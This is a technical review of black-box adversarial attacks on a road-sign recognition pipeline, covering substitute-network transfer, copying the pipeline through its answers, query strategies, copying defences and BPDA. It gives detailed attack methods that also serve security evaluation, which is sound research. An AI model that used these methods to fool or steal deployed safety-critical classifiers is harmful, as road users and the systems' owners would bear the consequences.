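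## Black-box sensor attack: a substitute trained on the same data

An attacker who doesn't have the main network's weights can train a similar network and use its gradients instead. This is the black-box sensor attack, and Gürel and colleagues carried it out in three steps:

1. They trained a substitute with the main network's architecture on the main network's training images, using the original labels.
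2. They ran the same projected gradient descent as in the white-box sensor attack, but on the substitute's loss.
3. They gave the finished images to the main network and to the whole pipeline and counted the correct answers.

The substitute and the main network normally have different weights after training, because training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order. The attacker doesn't query the pipeline until the attack images are finished, so the pipeline's outputs can't guide the attack.

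### A black box with known architecture and data

Knowing both the architecture and the training data is a strong assumption. The attack is grey-box in NIST's terms, but other researchers define the categories differently. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues describe a black-box attacker as one who knows neither the training data nor the type of classifier. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on detectors of faked media, uses "white box" for an attacker who shares the defender's dataset and architecture.

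The assumption is realistic for the road-sign recogniser, whose images come from a public benchmark and whose main architecture comes from a published paper, but a car maker could keep its own data and architecture secret. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023) grades attackers by how much their data overlap with the target's training data. The overlap is complete in the black-box sensor attack. The paper treats no overlap as closest to real commercial services, and cites evidence that attacks can be much less successful without a high overlap.

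### Transfer to first order

Let gₛ be the gradient of the substitute's loss and gₜ the gradient of the target's loss at the same image. The attacker can compute only gₛ, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign. For a small ε, the target's loss then rises by about

ΔLₜ ≈ ε · gₜ · sign(gₛ),

where the second dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

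Suppose an image has three pixels, with gₜ = (3, −1, 2) and gₛ = (2, 1, 1). The substitute's signs are (1, 1, 1), so the transferred attack raises the target's loss by ε(3 − 1 + 2) = 4ε. An attacker with the target's gradient would use the signs (1, −1, 1) and raise the loss by ε(3 + 1 + 2) = 6ε. The transferred attack achieves two thirds of the possible increase even though the substitute has the wrong sign for one of the three pixels.

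A wrong sign reduces the total gain by twice the size of the target's gradient at that pixel, because the attacker misses an increase in the loss and causes an equal decrease. Here the error had little effect because the target is not very sensitive to the second pixel. If the substitute had been wrong only about the first pixel, the total gain would have been zero.

Random signs gain nothing on average, but an attacker needs only slightly better agreement than chance. If the substitute's gradient signs match the target's on input values that hold 60% of the target's total absolute gradient, the attack achieves 60% − 40% = 20% of the white-box gain. That can be enough to change the label of an image with 3,072 values.

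Demontis and colleagues derive a similar result for a budget that limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. The share of the white-box gain that transfers is then the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. They call this cosine gradient alignment, and it is 0.76 in the three-pixel example.

These formulas assume that the loss changes linearly, which is reasonable for small perturbations. But over 1,000 steps and up to 32 brightness levels, both networks' gradients can change considerably. The formulas also describe only the main network's loss, not the pipeline's answer.

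### Why two networks have similar weaknesses

Alignment explains how an attack transfers, but not why separately trained networks have similar gradients. Researchers have looked for the cause in the models and in the data.

Demontis and colleagues emphasise model complexity and identify two factors besides alignment. The first is the size of the target's gradient, since a target that reacts strongly to small changes is easier to fool with any substitute. The second is the variability of the substitute's loss, meaning how much the loss at a given point would change if the attacker retrained on a different sample of the same kind of data. A complex model with little regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) can have peaks in its loss that come only from its particular training sample. Gradient steps may climb one of these peaks, but the target may not have a peak there.

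To test this, they trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with 5,900 images for the targets and a separate 5,900 for the substitutes. On average, the simpler, more strongly regularised models were better substitutes. Substitutes trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well, so an attacker doesn't need the target's exact training set for a task this simple.

Some of the targets were random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradient. Attacks made on other models still fooled them with small changes. In one tree, a node classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A transferred attack can therefore still work when part of the pipeline is non-differentiable and the attacker can't compute a gradient through it.

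These findings also mean that the closest copy of a network isn't always the best substitute for it. Gürel and colleagues copied the main network's architecture and don't report trying a more strongly regularised version, so their results may understate what an attacker with the same knowledge could do.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to the training data. They define a feature as any function of an image, and call it useful if its value correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation with a small perturbation. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so networks learn both robust and non-robust features. Two networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features,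 and a perturbation that manipulates those features will fool both.

Their main experiment used images that look mislabelled to a person. They took a photograph, say of a dog, changed it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set and trained a new network on the altered images. Because they chose the new labels at random, the visible content of the images was almost useless for predicting them. The new network still scored 63.3% on unaltered, correctly labelled test photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs.

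Ilyas and colleagues then connected this to transfer by training five architectures on a similar set of apparently mislabelled images, made with a network called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. This is a correlation across only five architectures, but it is what one would expect if shared features cause transfer.

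The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example, because some have another cause. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them can't learn to classify well. This result supports their account of transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also questions the sharp division between robust and non-robust features, arguing that both rely on the same underlying patterns.

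### When different gradients don't prevent transfer

If similar gradients help an attack to transfer, a defender might try to combine networks with very different gradients. Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, show that this isn't enough. They prove lower and upper bounds on the probability of transfer that depend on two properties, the similarity of the gradients and the smoothness of the models. A model is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance in the input, so a small β means a smooth model. Under their assumptions, the lower bound has roughly the form

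P(transfer) ≥ C − k · √(1 − S),

where C and k are positive and S is the lowest cosine similarity between the two gradients over all inputs and labels. The bound rises as the gradients become more similar. It probably can't predict a figure for a real network, because a single unusual input is enough to make S very low.

Smoothness matters because a gradient describes a network's behavior only very close to an image. Two networks can have perpendicular gradients at the original image, so a tiny step against one doesn't affect the other. If the networks aren't smooth, both gradients may change direction within the perturbation budget, and the perturbation may fool both networks.

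On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained one group of networks to have perpendicular gradients and another to have perpendicular gradients and be smooth. Under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 brightness levels), the first group classified 0% of images correctly and the second classified 50.5% correctly. The attacker had access to every network in the group, so this was a harder test than the black-box sensor attack.

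In the road-sign recogniser, the auxiliary networks have different inputs and tasks from the main network, so their gradients may differ too. But Gürel and colleagues don't report training the auxiliary networks to be smooth, so different gradients alone wouldn't guarantee that these networks withstand the attack.

Yang and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding by Demontis and colleagues that smoother substitutes help the attacker. Smoothness limits transfer if the networks' gradients are dissimilar, but makes it more reliable if they are similar. A substitute with the same architecture and training data as the main network probably has fairly similar gradients, so making it smoother would probably help the attacker. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) examines, from the attacker's side, how training methods affect smoothness and gradient similarity together.

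Later tests give conflicting results on whether adversarial training makes a network a better substitute. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested perturbations of 16 brightness levels on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that adversarial examples transferred better when made on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and found no consistent relation between robustness and transfer, with correlations from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack. Both results could be right if some robustness helps a substitute but more doesn't, since the second paper compared defended networks with each other and not with ordinary ones.

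### Results for the road-sign recogniser

These are the results of Gürel and colleagues for a main network with ordinary training, with the earlier white-box figures in the last column for comparison:

| Budget ε | Main network correct | Pipeline correct | Errors corrected, net | Errors corrected, net, in the white-box sensor attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.16% | 91.36% | 42% | 55% |
| 8 | 67.98% | 79.53% | 36% | 50% |
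| 16 | 47.56% | 61.21% | 26% | 41% |
| 32 | 25.69% | 41.85% | 22% | 23% |

The attack transfers well but is much weaker than the white-box attack. At a budget of 8, attacking with the main network's own gradients reduced its accuracy from 99.38% to 43.13%, while using the substitute's gradients reduced it to 67.98%. The drop from the transferred attack was therefore 56% as large. This figure rose from 44% at a budget of 4 to 77% at 32, partly because the white-box attack at 32 had already reduced accuracy almost to zero.

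Exact gradients help the attacker less against the pipeline than against the main network. At a budget of 8, using them instead of the substitute's gradients lowers the main network's accuracy by a further 25 points, but the pipeline's by only 8 points. Evidently, the auxiliary networks could correct many of the main network's additional errors.

The pipeline corrected a smaller share of errors in this test than under the white-box sensor attack. One likely reason is that the adversarial ratio was 0.2 instead of 0.8, which gave the main network more weight.

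Another possible reason is that a transferred attack needs larger changes to fool the main network as often, and these may have done more harm to the auxiliary networks. The main network scored almost the same under the white-box attack at a budget of 4 (67.31%) as under the black-box attack at a budget of 8 (67.98%), but the pipeline scored 85.39% under the white-box attack and 79.53% under the black-box attack. This comparison is inconclusive because the adversarial ratios differed. Running both attacks on a pipeline with one fixed set of weights would settle the question.

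The pipeline was also 4.6 to 12.4 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary main network against all ten transferred attacks that used fog, snow and the other distortions. Accuracy rose from 65.90% to 74.90% for the stronger JPEG attack and from 57.64% to 66.69% for the stronger warping attack.

Adversarial training protected against the transferred pixel attack much better than the pipeline did. At a budget of 8, a main network trained against perturbations of that size scored 89.02% by itself, almost 10 points more than the pipeline with an ordinary main network. Adding the pipeline to the adversarially trained network raised accuracy only to 90.23%. With a main network trained for a budget of 16 and attacked at 32, adding the pipeline lowered accuracy from 73.20% to 70.47%.

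These high scores may partly reflect a poorly matched substitute. Gürel and colleagues describe the substitute's training data as standard, so it was apparently an ordinary network even when the target was adversarially trained. At a budget of 8, a main network trained for a budget of 4 scored 90.23% in this test, but only 68.85% when the attack used the main network's own gradients.

Gürel and colleagues argue that the robustness doesn't come only from gradient masking, because the trends are similar under white-box and black-box attacks. This is good evidence for the main network. If its gradients were useless, a substitute's gradients could easily have done more damage, but they did less at every budget. The argument is weaker for the pipeline as a whole, because neither attack uses the auxiliary networks' gradients or is designed to change the output of the rules.

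### What happens when the substitute is a poorer match

An attacker with less knowledge has to guess the architecture, the data or the preprocessing. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) systematically measured the effect of wrong guesses in about 13,000 tests, using 14 attacks on three image tasks. It reports that attacks succeeded noticeably less often when the attacker's data source, architecture or class balance differed from the target's.

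The size of the loss varies widely. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, reports an attack on four convolutional networks at once. The attack succeeded in at least 99.4% of cases on those networks, but in only 32% to 68% on four models that use the transformer design, wholly or in part.

Preprocessing can weaken a transferred attack or leave it almost intact. In the same benchmark, the attack succeeded 93.8% of the time against NRP, a defence that tries to remove the perturbation before classification. It succeeded 20.6% of the time against DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with an image-generating model. The attacker made the examples without considering either defence, so the 20.6% doesn't measure how well DiffPure would resist an attack designed for it.

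A difference in preprocessing alone can also affect how well attacks transfer. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines Magika, a file-type model that Gmail uses, and considers a defender who changes which bytes of a file the model reads. Transfer fell significantly when the substitute and the defender's model read different bytes. But an attacker can search for the defender's settings and train new substitutes with them, so the protection may last only as long as the settings stay secret.

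In the road-sign recogniser, the substitute has the same architecture, training data and input as the main network. The 18 auxiliary networks have different inputs and labels, so the black-box sensor attack is poorly matched to them. This may be a large part of why the pipeline still helps against the attack.

A substitute can also be more closely related to the target than a network trained separately on the same data. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) studied speech-recognition models that companies make by training a public model further on private recordings. An attacker can download the public model and use its gradients without knowing anything about the private recordings. These attacks raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% and were often nearly as strong as white-box attacks.

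Nafez and colleagues' work also shows how a defence can become too specialised. They first trained the private models to resist attacks made on the public one, which worked well against those attacks. But the models remained vulnerable to an attacker who trained a new substitute with the same defence, so the researchers had to add another kind of training. A good result against one substitute may therefore be weak evidence that a defence will work against another.

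### Attacking several substitutes at once

An attacker can depend less on any one substitute by training several and raising the sum of their losses. In the three-pixel example, the first substitute's gradient, (2, 1, 1), has the wrong sign for the second pixel, and the attack using it gained 4ε. A second substitute, with gradient (−1, −2, 1), has the wrong sign for the first pixel and would gain nothing by itself. The two gradients sum to (1, −1, 2), whose signs are all correct, so the combined attack gains the full 6ε.

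Adding the substitutes cancels their errors here because they are wrong about different pixels. It wouldn't help if both were wrong about the same pixel. Substitutes with different architectures are probably less likely to share errors than copies that differ only in their random starting weights, but each may match the target less well.

*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that attack success on seven target models rose in a regular trend as the attacker added substitutes. With only a few substitutes, however, the result depended heavily on which ones the attacker chose. The same uncertainty affects any test with a single substitute, including the black-box sensor attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which tests pipelines that clean an image before classifying it, reports that the choice of substitute can also make transfer look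 stronger than it is.

Yang and colleagues ran a much more demanding black-box test on their own defence. They used three groups of substitutes, with 3, 5 and 8 networks, and attacked each group from three random starting points with two different loss functions. This gave 18 attempts per image, and an image counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. Their defence kept more than 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.06 (about 15 brightness levels), while every other defence they compared fell below 6%.

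Gürel and colleagues describe only one substitute, and they don't mention repeated attempts on the same image. An attacker with the same training images could train several, because training small networks on 14,880 small images takes little compute. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends that organisations test a model with more than two substitutes, at least one very similar to the target and at least one dissimilar. For the road-sign recogniser, the similar one could be the existing copy of the main network, and a dissimilar one might use another architecture or stronger regularisation. The pipeline's accuracy would then be the share of images it classifies correctly under the attacks from every substitute.

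## Black-box pipeline attack: distilling the whole system

A substitute trained on the original labels can imitate only the main network. In the black-box pipeline attack, the attacker takes the labels from the pipeline's own answers, so they also depend on the auxiliary networks and the rules. Gürel and colleagues carried out the attack in five steps:

1. They ran the original training images through the finished pipeline and recorded its answers.
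2. They replaced the true labels of the images with these answers.
3. They trained one neural network, the copy, on the relabelled images. It had the same architecture as the main network.
4. They ran projected gradient descent on the copy, with 1,000 steps as before, to make adversarial versions of the test images.
5. They gave the finished images to the main network and to the pipeline and counted the correct answers.

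The copy is an ordinary neural network, so the attacker can compute its gradient at any image. GrabCut, the edge operator and the yes/no outputs no longer block the attack, because they affect the copy only through the recorded answers.

The attacker doesn't need the weights of any model in the pipeline, but needs to be able to submit 14,880 images and read the outputs. The attacker also needs suitable images and an architecture for the copy, and here has the defender's own images and architecture. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), a study of copying image classifiers through their outputs, treats an attacker with this much knowledge as a special case and concentrates on attackers who lack it.

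### More damage, mostly to the main network

These are the results for a main network with ordinary training. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the black-box sensor attack:

| Budget ε | Main network correct | Pipeline correct | Errors corrected, net | Change, main network | Change, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81.17% | 89.76% | 46% | −3.99 | −1.60 |
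| 8 | 60.52% | 76.18% | 40% | −7.46 | −3.35 |
| 16 | 37.60% | 56.07% | 30% | −9.96 | −5.14 |
| 32 | 24.28% | 37.50% | 17% | −1.41 | −4.35 |

Distilling the pipeline gives a stronger attack than copying the main network. But at the three smaller budgets, most of the additional damage is to the main network, which the attacker was not trying to copy.

The share of the main network's errors that the pipeline corrected rose from 42% to 46% at a budget of 4, from 36% to 40% at 8 and from 26% to 30% at 16. It fell only at 32, from 22% to 17%. It also rose for nine of the ten attacks that used fog, snow and the other distortions. If the copy had picked up much about the auxiliary networks and the rules, the attack should have fooled them more often and lowered this share. The adversarial ratio was 0.2 in both sets of tests, so a change in the rule weights can't explain the difference.

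The attack is also weaker against the pipeline than the white-box sensor attack, which reduced the pipeline's accuracy to 71.76% at a budget of 8. Exact gradients from one of the 19 networks lowered accuracy more than approximate gradients meant to represent all of them.

### How much the copy can learn about the rules

The pipeline's answers on clean images contain very little information about its rules. It labels 98.28% of clean test images correctly. At that accuracy, only about 256 (1.72%) of the 14,880 training labels would differ from the true ones, and the rest would be the same as in the black-box sensor attack.

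This is an inference, because Gürel and colleagues don't report how often the pipeline mislabels its training images. The real rate is probably lower, since they trained the networks on those images.

Not all of the 256 labels would come from the rules, because the pipeline may repeat some of the main network's errors. The other models overruled a correct answer on at least 43 test images, which corresponds to about 164 training images. When the other models overrule a mistake by the main network, the pipeline outputs the true label, so the attacker can't tell this case from one in which every model was right.

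The copy could also memorise so few unusual labels without learning a general pattern from them. Gürel and colleagues trained their networks for 50,000 steps of 200 images each, or about 670 passes through the training set.

In the octagon example with invented weights, the two octagon networks together could overrule the main network if its weight were 1, but not if it were 3. These two pipelines behave very differently under attack, but they give the same answer whenever all their sensors are right. The sensors are nearly always all right on clean images, so an attacker would get almost the same training set from both pipelines.

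It is therefore surprising that the main network's accuracy differs between the two black-box attacks by up to 10 points for ordinary pixel changes and up to 14 points for the other distortions. The few changed labels may have acted as mild regularisation, which can make a network a better substitute. The difference may also come from the random starting weights. Gürel and colleagues describe only one substitute of each kind, and the same two networks probably produced the images for all 14 comparisons, so the agreement between those comparisons doesn't rule out chance. Training ten substitutes of each kind would show whether the difference is due to chance.

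### Fidelity on clean and on attacked images

Researchers who study model extraction, the copying of a model through its answers, distinguish a copy's accuracy from its fidelity. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define accuracy as agreement with the true labels and fidelity as agreement with the target, including its mistakes. If they count only the top label, fidelity is

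P(copy(x) = target(x)), for x drawn from a distribution D.

The choice of D matters a great deal and depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a cheap replacement for the target cares about ordinary inputs, while Jagielski and colleagues note that one who wants to make adversarial examples would care about perturbed inputs.

For the road-sign recogniser, a copy can agree with the pipeline on nearly all clean images but on far fewer attacked ones. Suppose an attacker used the main network as the copy. The main network is right on 99.38% of clean test images and the pipeline is wrong on 1.72%, so they agree on at least 97.66%. Under the white-box sensor attack with a budget of 8, the pipeline is right and the main network wrong on at least 28.6% of the images, so they agree on at most 71.4%.

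The main network reaches a clean fidelity of 97.66% without containing any information about the rules. That figure would normally look excellent. For comparison, *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study on a different task in which an attacker with all the training data and training settings reached at most 93.4%.

High fidelity on clean images doesn't guarantee useful gradients either, because a label shows only which side of a decision boundary an image is on. Suppose u measures how clearly the word STOP appears and v measures how octagonal the border is. On clean images, both are 1 for a stop sign and −1 for any other sign. The target outputs "stop" if u + 2v is positive, and the copy outputs "stop" if u is positive. Their outputs match on every clean image, but the copy's gradient with respect to v is zero.

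If the attacker can change each measurement by up to 1.5, an attack on the copy lowers u from 1 to −0.5 and leaves v at 1. This fools the copy, but the target's score is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so it still answers "stop". The attack fails because the copy's gradient is misleading. With the same budget, lowering both measurements would bring the target's score to −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 and fool it.

Many copies can fit the same set of answers about equally well. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) studies such sets by randomly switching off parts of a stolen copy, which yields 5,000 variants at each of ten settings. A tester could use the same method to measure how much gradients vary among road-sign copies with similar fidelity.

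*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a guide to designing and evaluating extraction attacks, recommends reporting both accuracy and fidelity for substitutes built to make adversarial examples. Gürel and colleagues report neither for their copy. The copy's fidelity on the attacked images would be especially useful, and they had everything they needed to calculate it.

### Probabilities instead of single labels

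The simplest improvement is to record the pipeline's probabilities, if it returns them. Distillation usually trains the copy on another model's probabilities, often after making them more even with a "temperature" T. Jagielski and colleagues raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08 become 0.77 and 0.23, so the less likely answer has more influence on the training.

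Probabilities would reveal much more about the rules than labels do. In the two-class version of the pipeline, an attacker can recover the score from the probability p as log(p/(1 − p)). In the octagon example with a main-network weight of 1, a stop sign has a probability of 0.924 and a score of 2.5 if all three sensors are right. If the permissive octagon network fails, the probability is 0.731 and the score is 1. The label is "stop" both times, but the scores differ by 1.5, which is the weight of the permissive network.

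However, these probabilities change in jumps. Each of the three sensors outputs one of two values, so the score can take at most eight values. The attacker may be able to tell when a sensor has changed its output, but not when it is close to changing. A pipeline that passes on its sensors' probabilities, as COLEP does, would reveal both.

### Queries near the decision boundary

An attacker who receives only labels can choose more informative images. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) developed a way of doing this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the work that introduced the use of copied models for adversarial attacks. Their attacker starts with a few images, obtains the target's labels and trains a first copy. From every image x, the attacker then makes a new one,

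x′ = x + λ · sign(∇F(x)),

where F is the copy's output for the label that the target gave to x, and λ is the step size. The attacker obtains labels for the new images, trains the copy again on the enlarged set and repeats the process. Papernot and colleagues call this Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, after the matrix of a network's derivatives.

A positive λ increases the copy's score for the current label and a negative λ reduces it. When λ alternated between positive and negative, the copy of a neural network agreed with its target on 89.28% of test images after nine rounds, compared with 78.01% for a fixed positive λ.

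Each round doubles the number of images. With 100 starting images, three rounds require 800 queries, six require 6,400 and ten require 102,400. Papernot and colleagues reduced the ten-round total to 3,600 queries by extending only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third.

An attack using 800 queries fooled digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google on 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial images, respectively. The perturbations were 0.3 of the brightness range, or about 76 levels, which is more than twice the largest budget in the road-sign tests.

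They also attacked a single network trained on all 43 German road signs. By their formula, six rounds take 32,000 queries when starting from 500 images and 64,000 when starting from 1,000. At one of the larger perturbation sizes, between 64% and 69% of the adversarial images fooled the target. The copy that started from 500 images was the least accurate (60.12%, against 71.42% for the other two), but its adversarial examples transferred about as well or better. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence against model stealing, likewise notes that copies built this way approximate the target's decision boundaries but are much less accurate than other copies.

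The same idea would suit the road-sign pipeline because perturbed images make its models disagree. In the black-box pipeline attack with a budget of 8, the pipeline was right and the main network wrong on at least 15.66% of the test images. If the training images behaved similarly, another 14,880 queries with perturbed versions of them would produce at least 2,330 labels that differ from the main network's, compared with perhaps 164 for clean images. A copy trained on these labels would be less sensitive to changes that fool only the main network, so its gradients should point more towards changes that also fool the other models. Gürel and colleagues don't report trying this.

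Other strategies move the images differently. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) compares the single step of Papernot and colleagues with several alternatives. One searches along a line for the point where the target's label changes. Another takes many gradient steps on the copy and reaches the regions of many classes, not just the nearest boundary. A third, used as a baseline, randomly raises or lowers each colour channel of the whole image and needs no gradient. In all of these, the attacker queries the target to train the copy. Querying the target while searching for a particular adversarial example is a different kind of attack.

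### Unrelated and generated images

Attackers without road-sign photographs can use other pictures. Orekondy and colleagues sent a target classifier random images unrelated to its task and trained a copy on the probabilities it returned. This worked even when the copy had a different architecture, and they estimate that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could cost as little as $30. However, according to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the method assumes that the service always returns all its probabilities, and it lets the attacker start from a large public model.

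The attacker need not make more queries than in the attack on the road-sign pipeline. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) limits the attacker to as many queries as the target had training images, the number Gürel and colleagues also used, and finds that the attacker can still approximate the targets with pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection.

How different the pictures can be depends on the task. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), the target recognised small photographs from CIFAR-10 with 95.5% accuracy. A copy trained with other everyday photographs reached 93.5%, but one trained with pictures of house numbers reached at most 66.6%.

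If a pipeline uses rules, querying it with unrelated pictures could help an attacker copy those rules. A photograph of a bird might produce a combination of sensor outputs that never occurs for a clean road sign, such as a red ring together with an octagon, and the pipeline's answer would show how the rules resolve it. A copy trained on these answers might represent the rules better but the appearance of road signs worse. No published test of the road-sign pipeline settles which effect is larger.

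Attackers can also generate the images. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker first trains a substitute model on synthetic pictures from an image generator. They then select the same number of pictures from each category, query the target for one label per picture and train the substitute on those labels. Finally, they use the substitute for adversarial attacks. Most of the training happens before the first query, which keeps the number of queries low.

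Fully "data-free" methods train the image generator during the attack to produce pictures on which the copy and the target disagree. Improving the generator requires the target's gradient, which the attacker estimates by changing a picture slightly in several random directions and comparing the target's outputs. *MAZE* (2020) needs m + 1 queries for each estimate with m directions. It allows 30 million queries by default, about 2,000 times as many as in the attack on the road-sign pipeline.

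If the target returns only labels, most small changes to the input don't change the label, so the estimated gradient is zero, as with the octagon detector that has a yes/no output. *CaBaGe* (2024) notes that an early method of this type performs worse on label-only targets. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) describes a method designed for them.

| Attack | Images the attacker starts with | Queries |
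|---|---|---|
| Gürel and colleagues, road-sign pipeline | 14,880 original training images | 14,880 |
| Papernot and colleagues, digits | 100 | 800 to 6,400 |
| Papernot and colleagues, road signs | 500 or 1,000 | 32,000 or 64,000 |
| *MAZE* | none | 30 million by default |

### Targets without gradients

Copying is most useful against a system whose own gradients are misleading. Papernot and colleagues tested this on defensive distillation, a defence that makes a network's gradients very small near its training images. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to the defended network, but succeeded when they applied it to a copy, which had learned the network's answers without its small gradients.

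However, non-differentiable systems may be harder to copy accurately. Papernot and colleagues trained neural networks to copy five kinds of digit classifier. The copy of a decision tree agreed with its target on only 62.75% of test images, while the other copies agreed on 78% to 82%. They suggest that the tree's abrupt changes are the cause. A pipeline with many cut-offs could be similarly hard to copy, especially if some cut-offs affect only rare inputs.

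Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some small networks take an enormous number of queries to copy exactly. Such a network can output zero for all but a fraction p⁻ᵏ of possible inputs, where p is the number of values each component of the input can take and k grows with the width of the network. With 256 brightness levels and k = 4, that is one input in 4.3 billion. These networks are worst cases built for the proof, but a rule that responds only to one exact four-byte pattern would be just as hard to find with random queries.

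The architecture of the copy also matters, although researchers disagree about how much. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls it fundamental to successful extraction. Papernot and colleagues conclude that its effect on transfer is limited, but in one of their tests the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76% across nine architectures. For the road-sign pipeline, Gürel and colleagues tried only the main network's architecture, which may be one reason the copy resembled the main network so closely.

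### Defences against copying

A service can limit the number of queries per user. This would stop *MAZE* at its default budget but would be unlikely to stop an attack that needs only 800 queries, and Papernot and colleagues point out that several users can divide the queries among themselves. In the attack on the road-sign pipeline, the queries are also ordinary photographs of road signs, so no individual image would look suspicious. A limit doesn't help if the attacker owns the device that contains the recogniser and can run it privately.

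Other defences alter the answers. Orekondy and colleagues discuss rounding the probabilities or returning only some of them. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) proposes gradient redirection, in which the defender changes the probabilities so that training on them pushes the copy in a direction the defender chooses.

An attacker who uses only the top label can ignore any change to the output that leaves that label the same. Papernot and colleagues used only the labels from Amazon's service and discarded the probabilities. To mislead such an attacker, the defender would have to return wrong labels, which is hardly acceptable for road signs. Random variation in the answers also gives limited protection, because the attacker can repeat a query and take the most common answer.

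These defences can make copying harder, but probably can't prevent it. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* cites a proof that an attacker can steal any model with enough queries. The number needed may be impractically large, as the worst cases of Jagielski and colleagues show.

A defender can instead accept that attackers will copy the system and try to make its decisions more robust. Against the black-box pipeline attack with a perturbation budget of 8, a main network adversarially trained at that budget was 87.11% accurate by itself, almost 11 points more than the pipeline with an ordinary main network. Adding the pipeline raised its accuracy to 89.40%. At an attack budget of 32, however, adding the pipeline to a main network trained at a budget of 16 lowered accuracy from 70.09% to 68.44%.

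As in the black-box sensor attack, the scores for adversarially trained networks may be too favourable. Gürel and colleagues tested all their models on the same adversarial images, so the attacker apparently copied one pipeline and used the resulting images against the others. Attacking each pipeline with images made from its own copy could have been more effective. The pipeline whose main network they trained for a budget of 32 gets 8.54% of clean test images wrong. At that rate, about 1,270 of the 14,880 labels used to train its copy would differ from the true ones, five times as many as for the pipeline with an ordinary main network.

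## Attacks on the whole pipeline that the three settings leave out

Each of the three attacks takes its gradient from a single ordinary network. The three settings leave out attackers who know the whole pipeline and can work around the parts that have no gradient. They also leave out attackers who know nothing about the pipeline but can search for adversarial examples using only its answers.

### A stand-in for the backward pass

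Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the system and stores the intermediate results. The backward pass starts at the loss and multiplies the derivatives of the steps in reverse order. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which changes only the backward pass.

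Suppose a system computes f(g(x)), where g is a step without a useful derivative and f is everything after it. The attacker chooses a differentiable function q whose output is close to that of g, and uses

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z) · ∇q(x), with z = g(x).

Many defences clean an image before classifying it, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can then let q(x) = x, which has a derivative of 1, and the formula becomes

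∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), with z = g(x).

In other words, the attacker cleans the image, computes the network's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one.

For example, let g round every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. A pixel at 122 becomes 128, and a small change to the pixel doesn't affect the result, so the true derivative is zero and projected gradient descent doesn't change the pixel. If the network's gradient at 128 is positive, BPDA raises the pixel by one level per step. The network's input stays the same until the pixel reaches 137, which rounds to 144. With a perturbation budget of 8, the pixel would stop at 130 and still round to 128, so changing it wouldn't help the attack. The attack has to rely on other pixels that start closer to a cut-off.

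Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes was far less effective and sometimes failed completely. BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step follows a slightly inaccurate gradient.

They tested nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference, all of which claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Using BPDA and related methods, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. These are some of the results:

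| Defence | Accuracy in its designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

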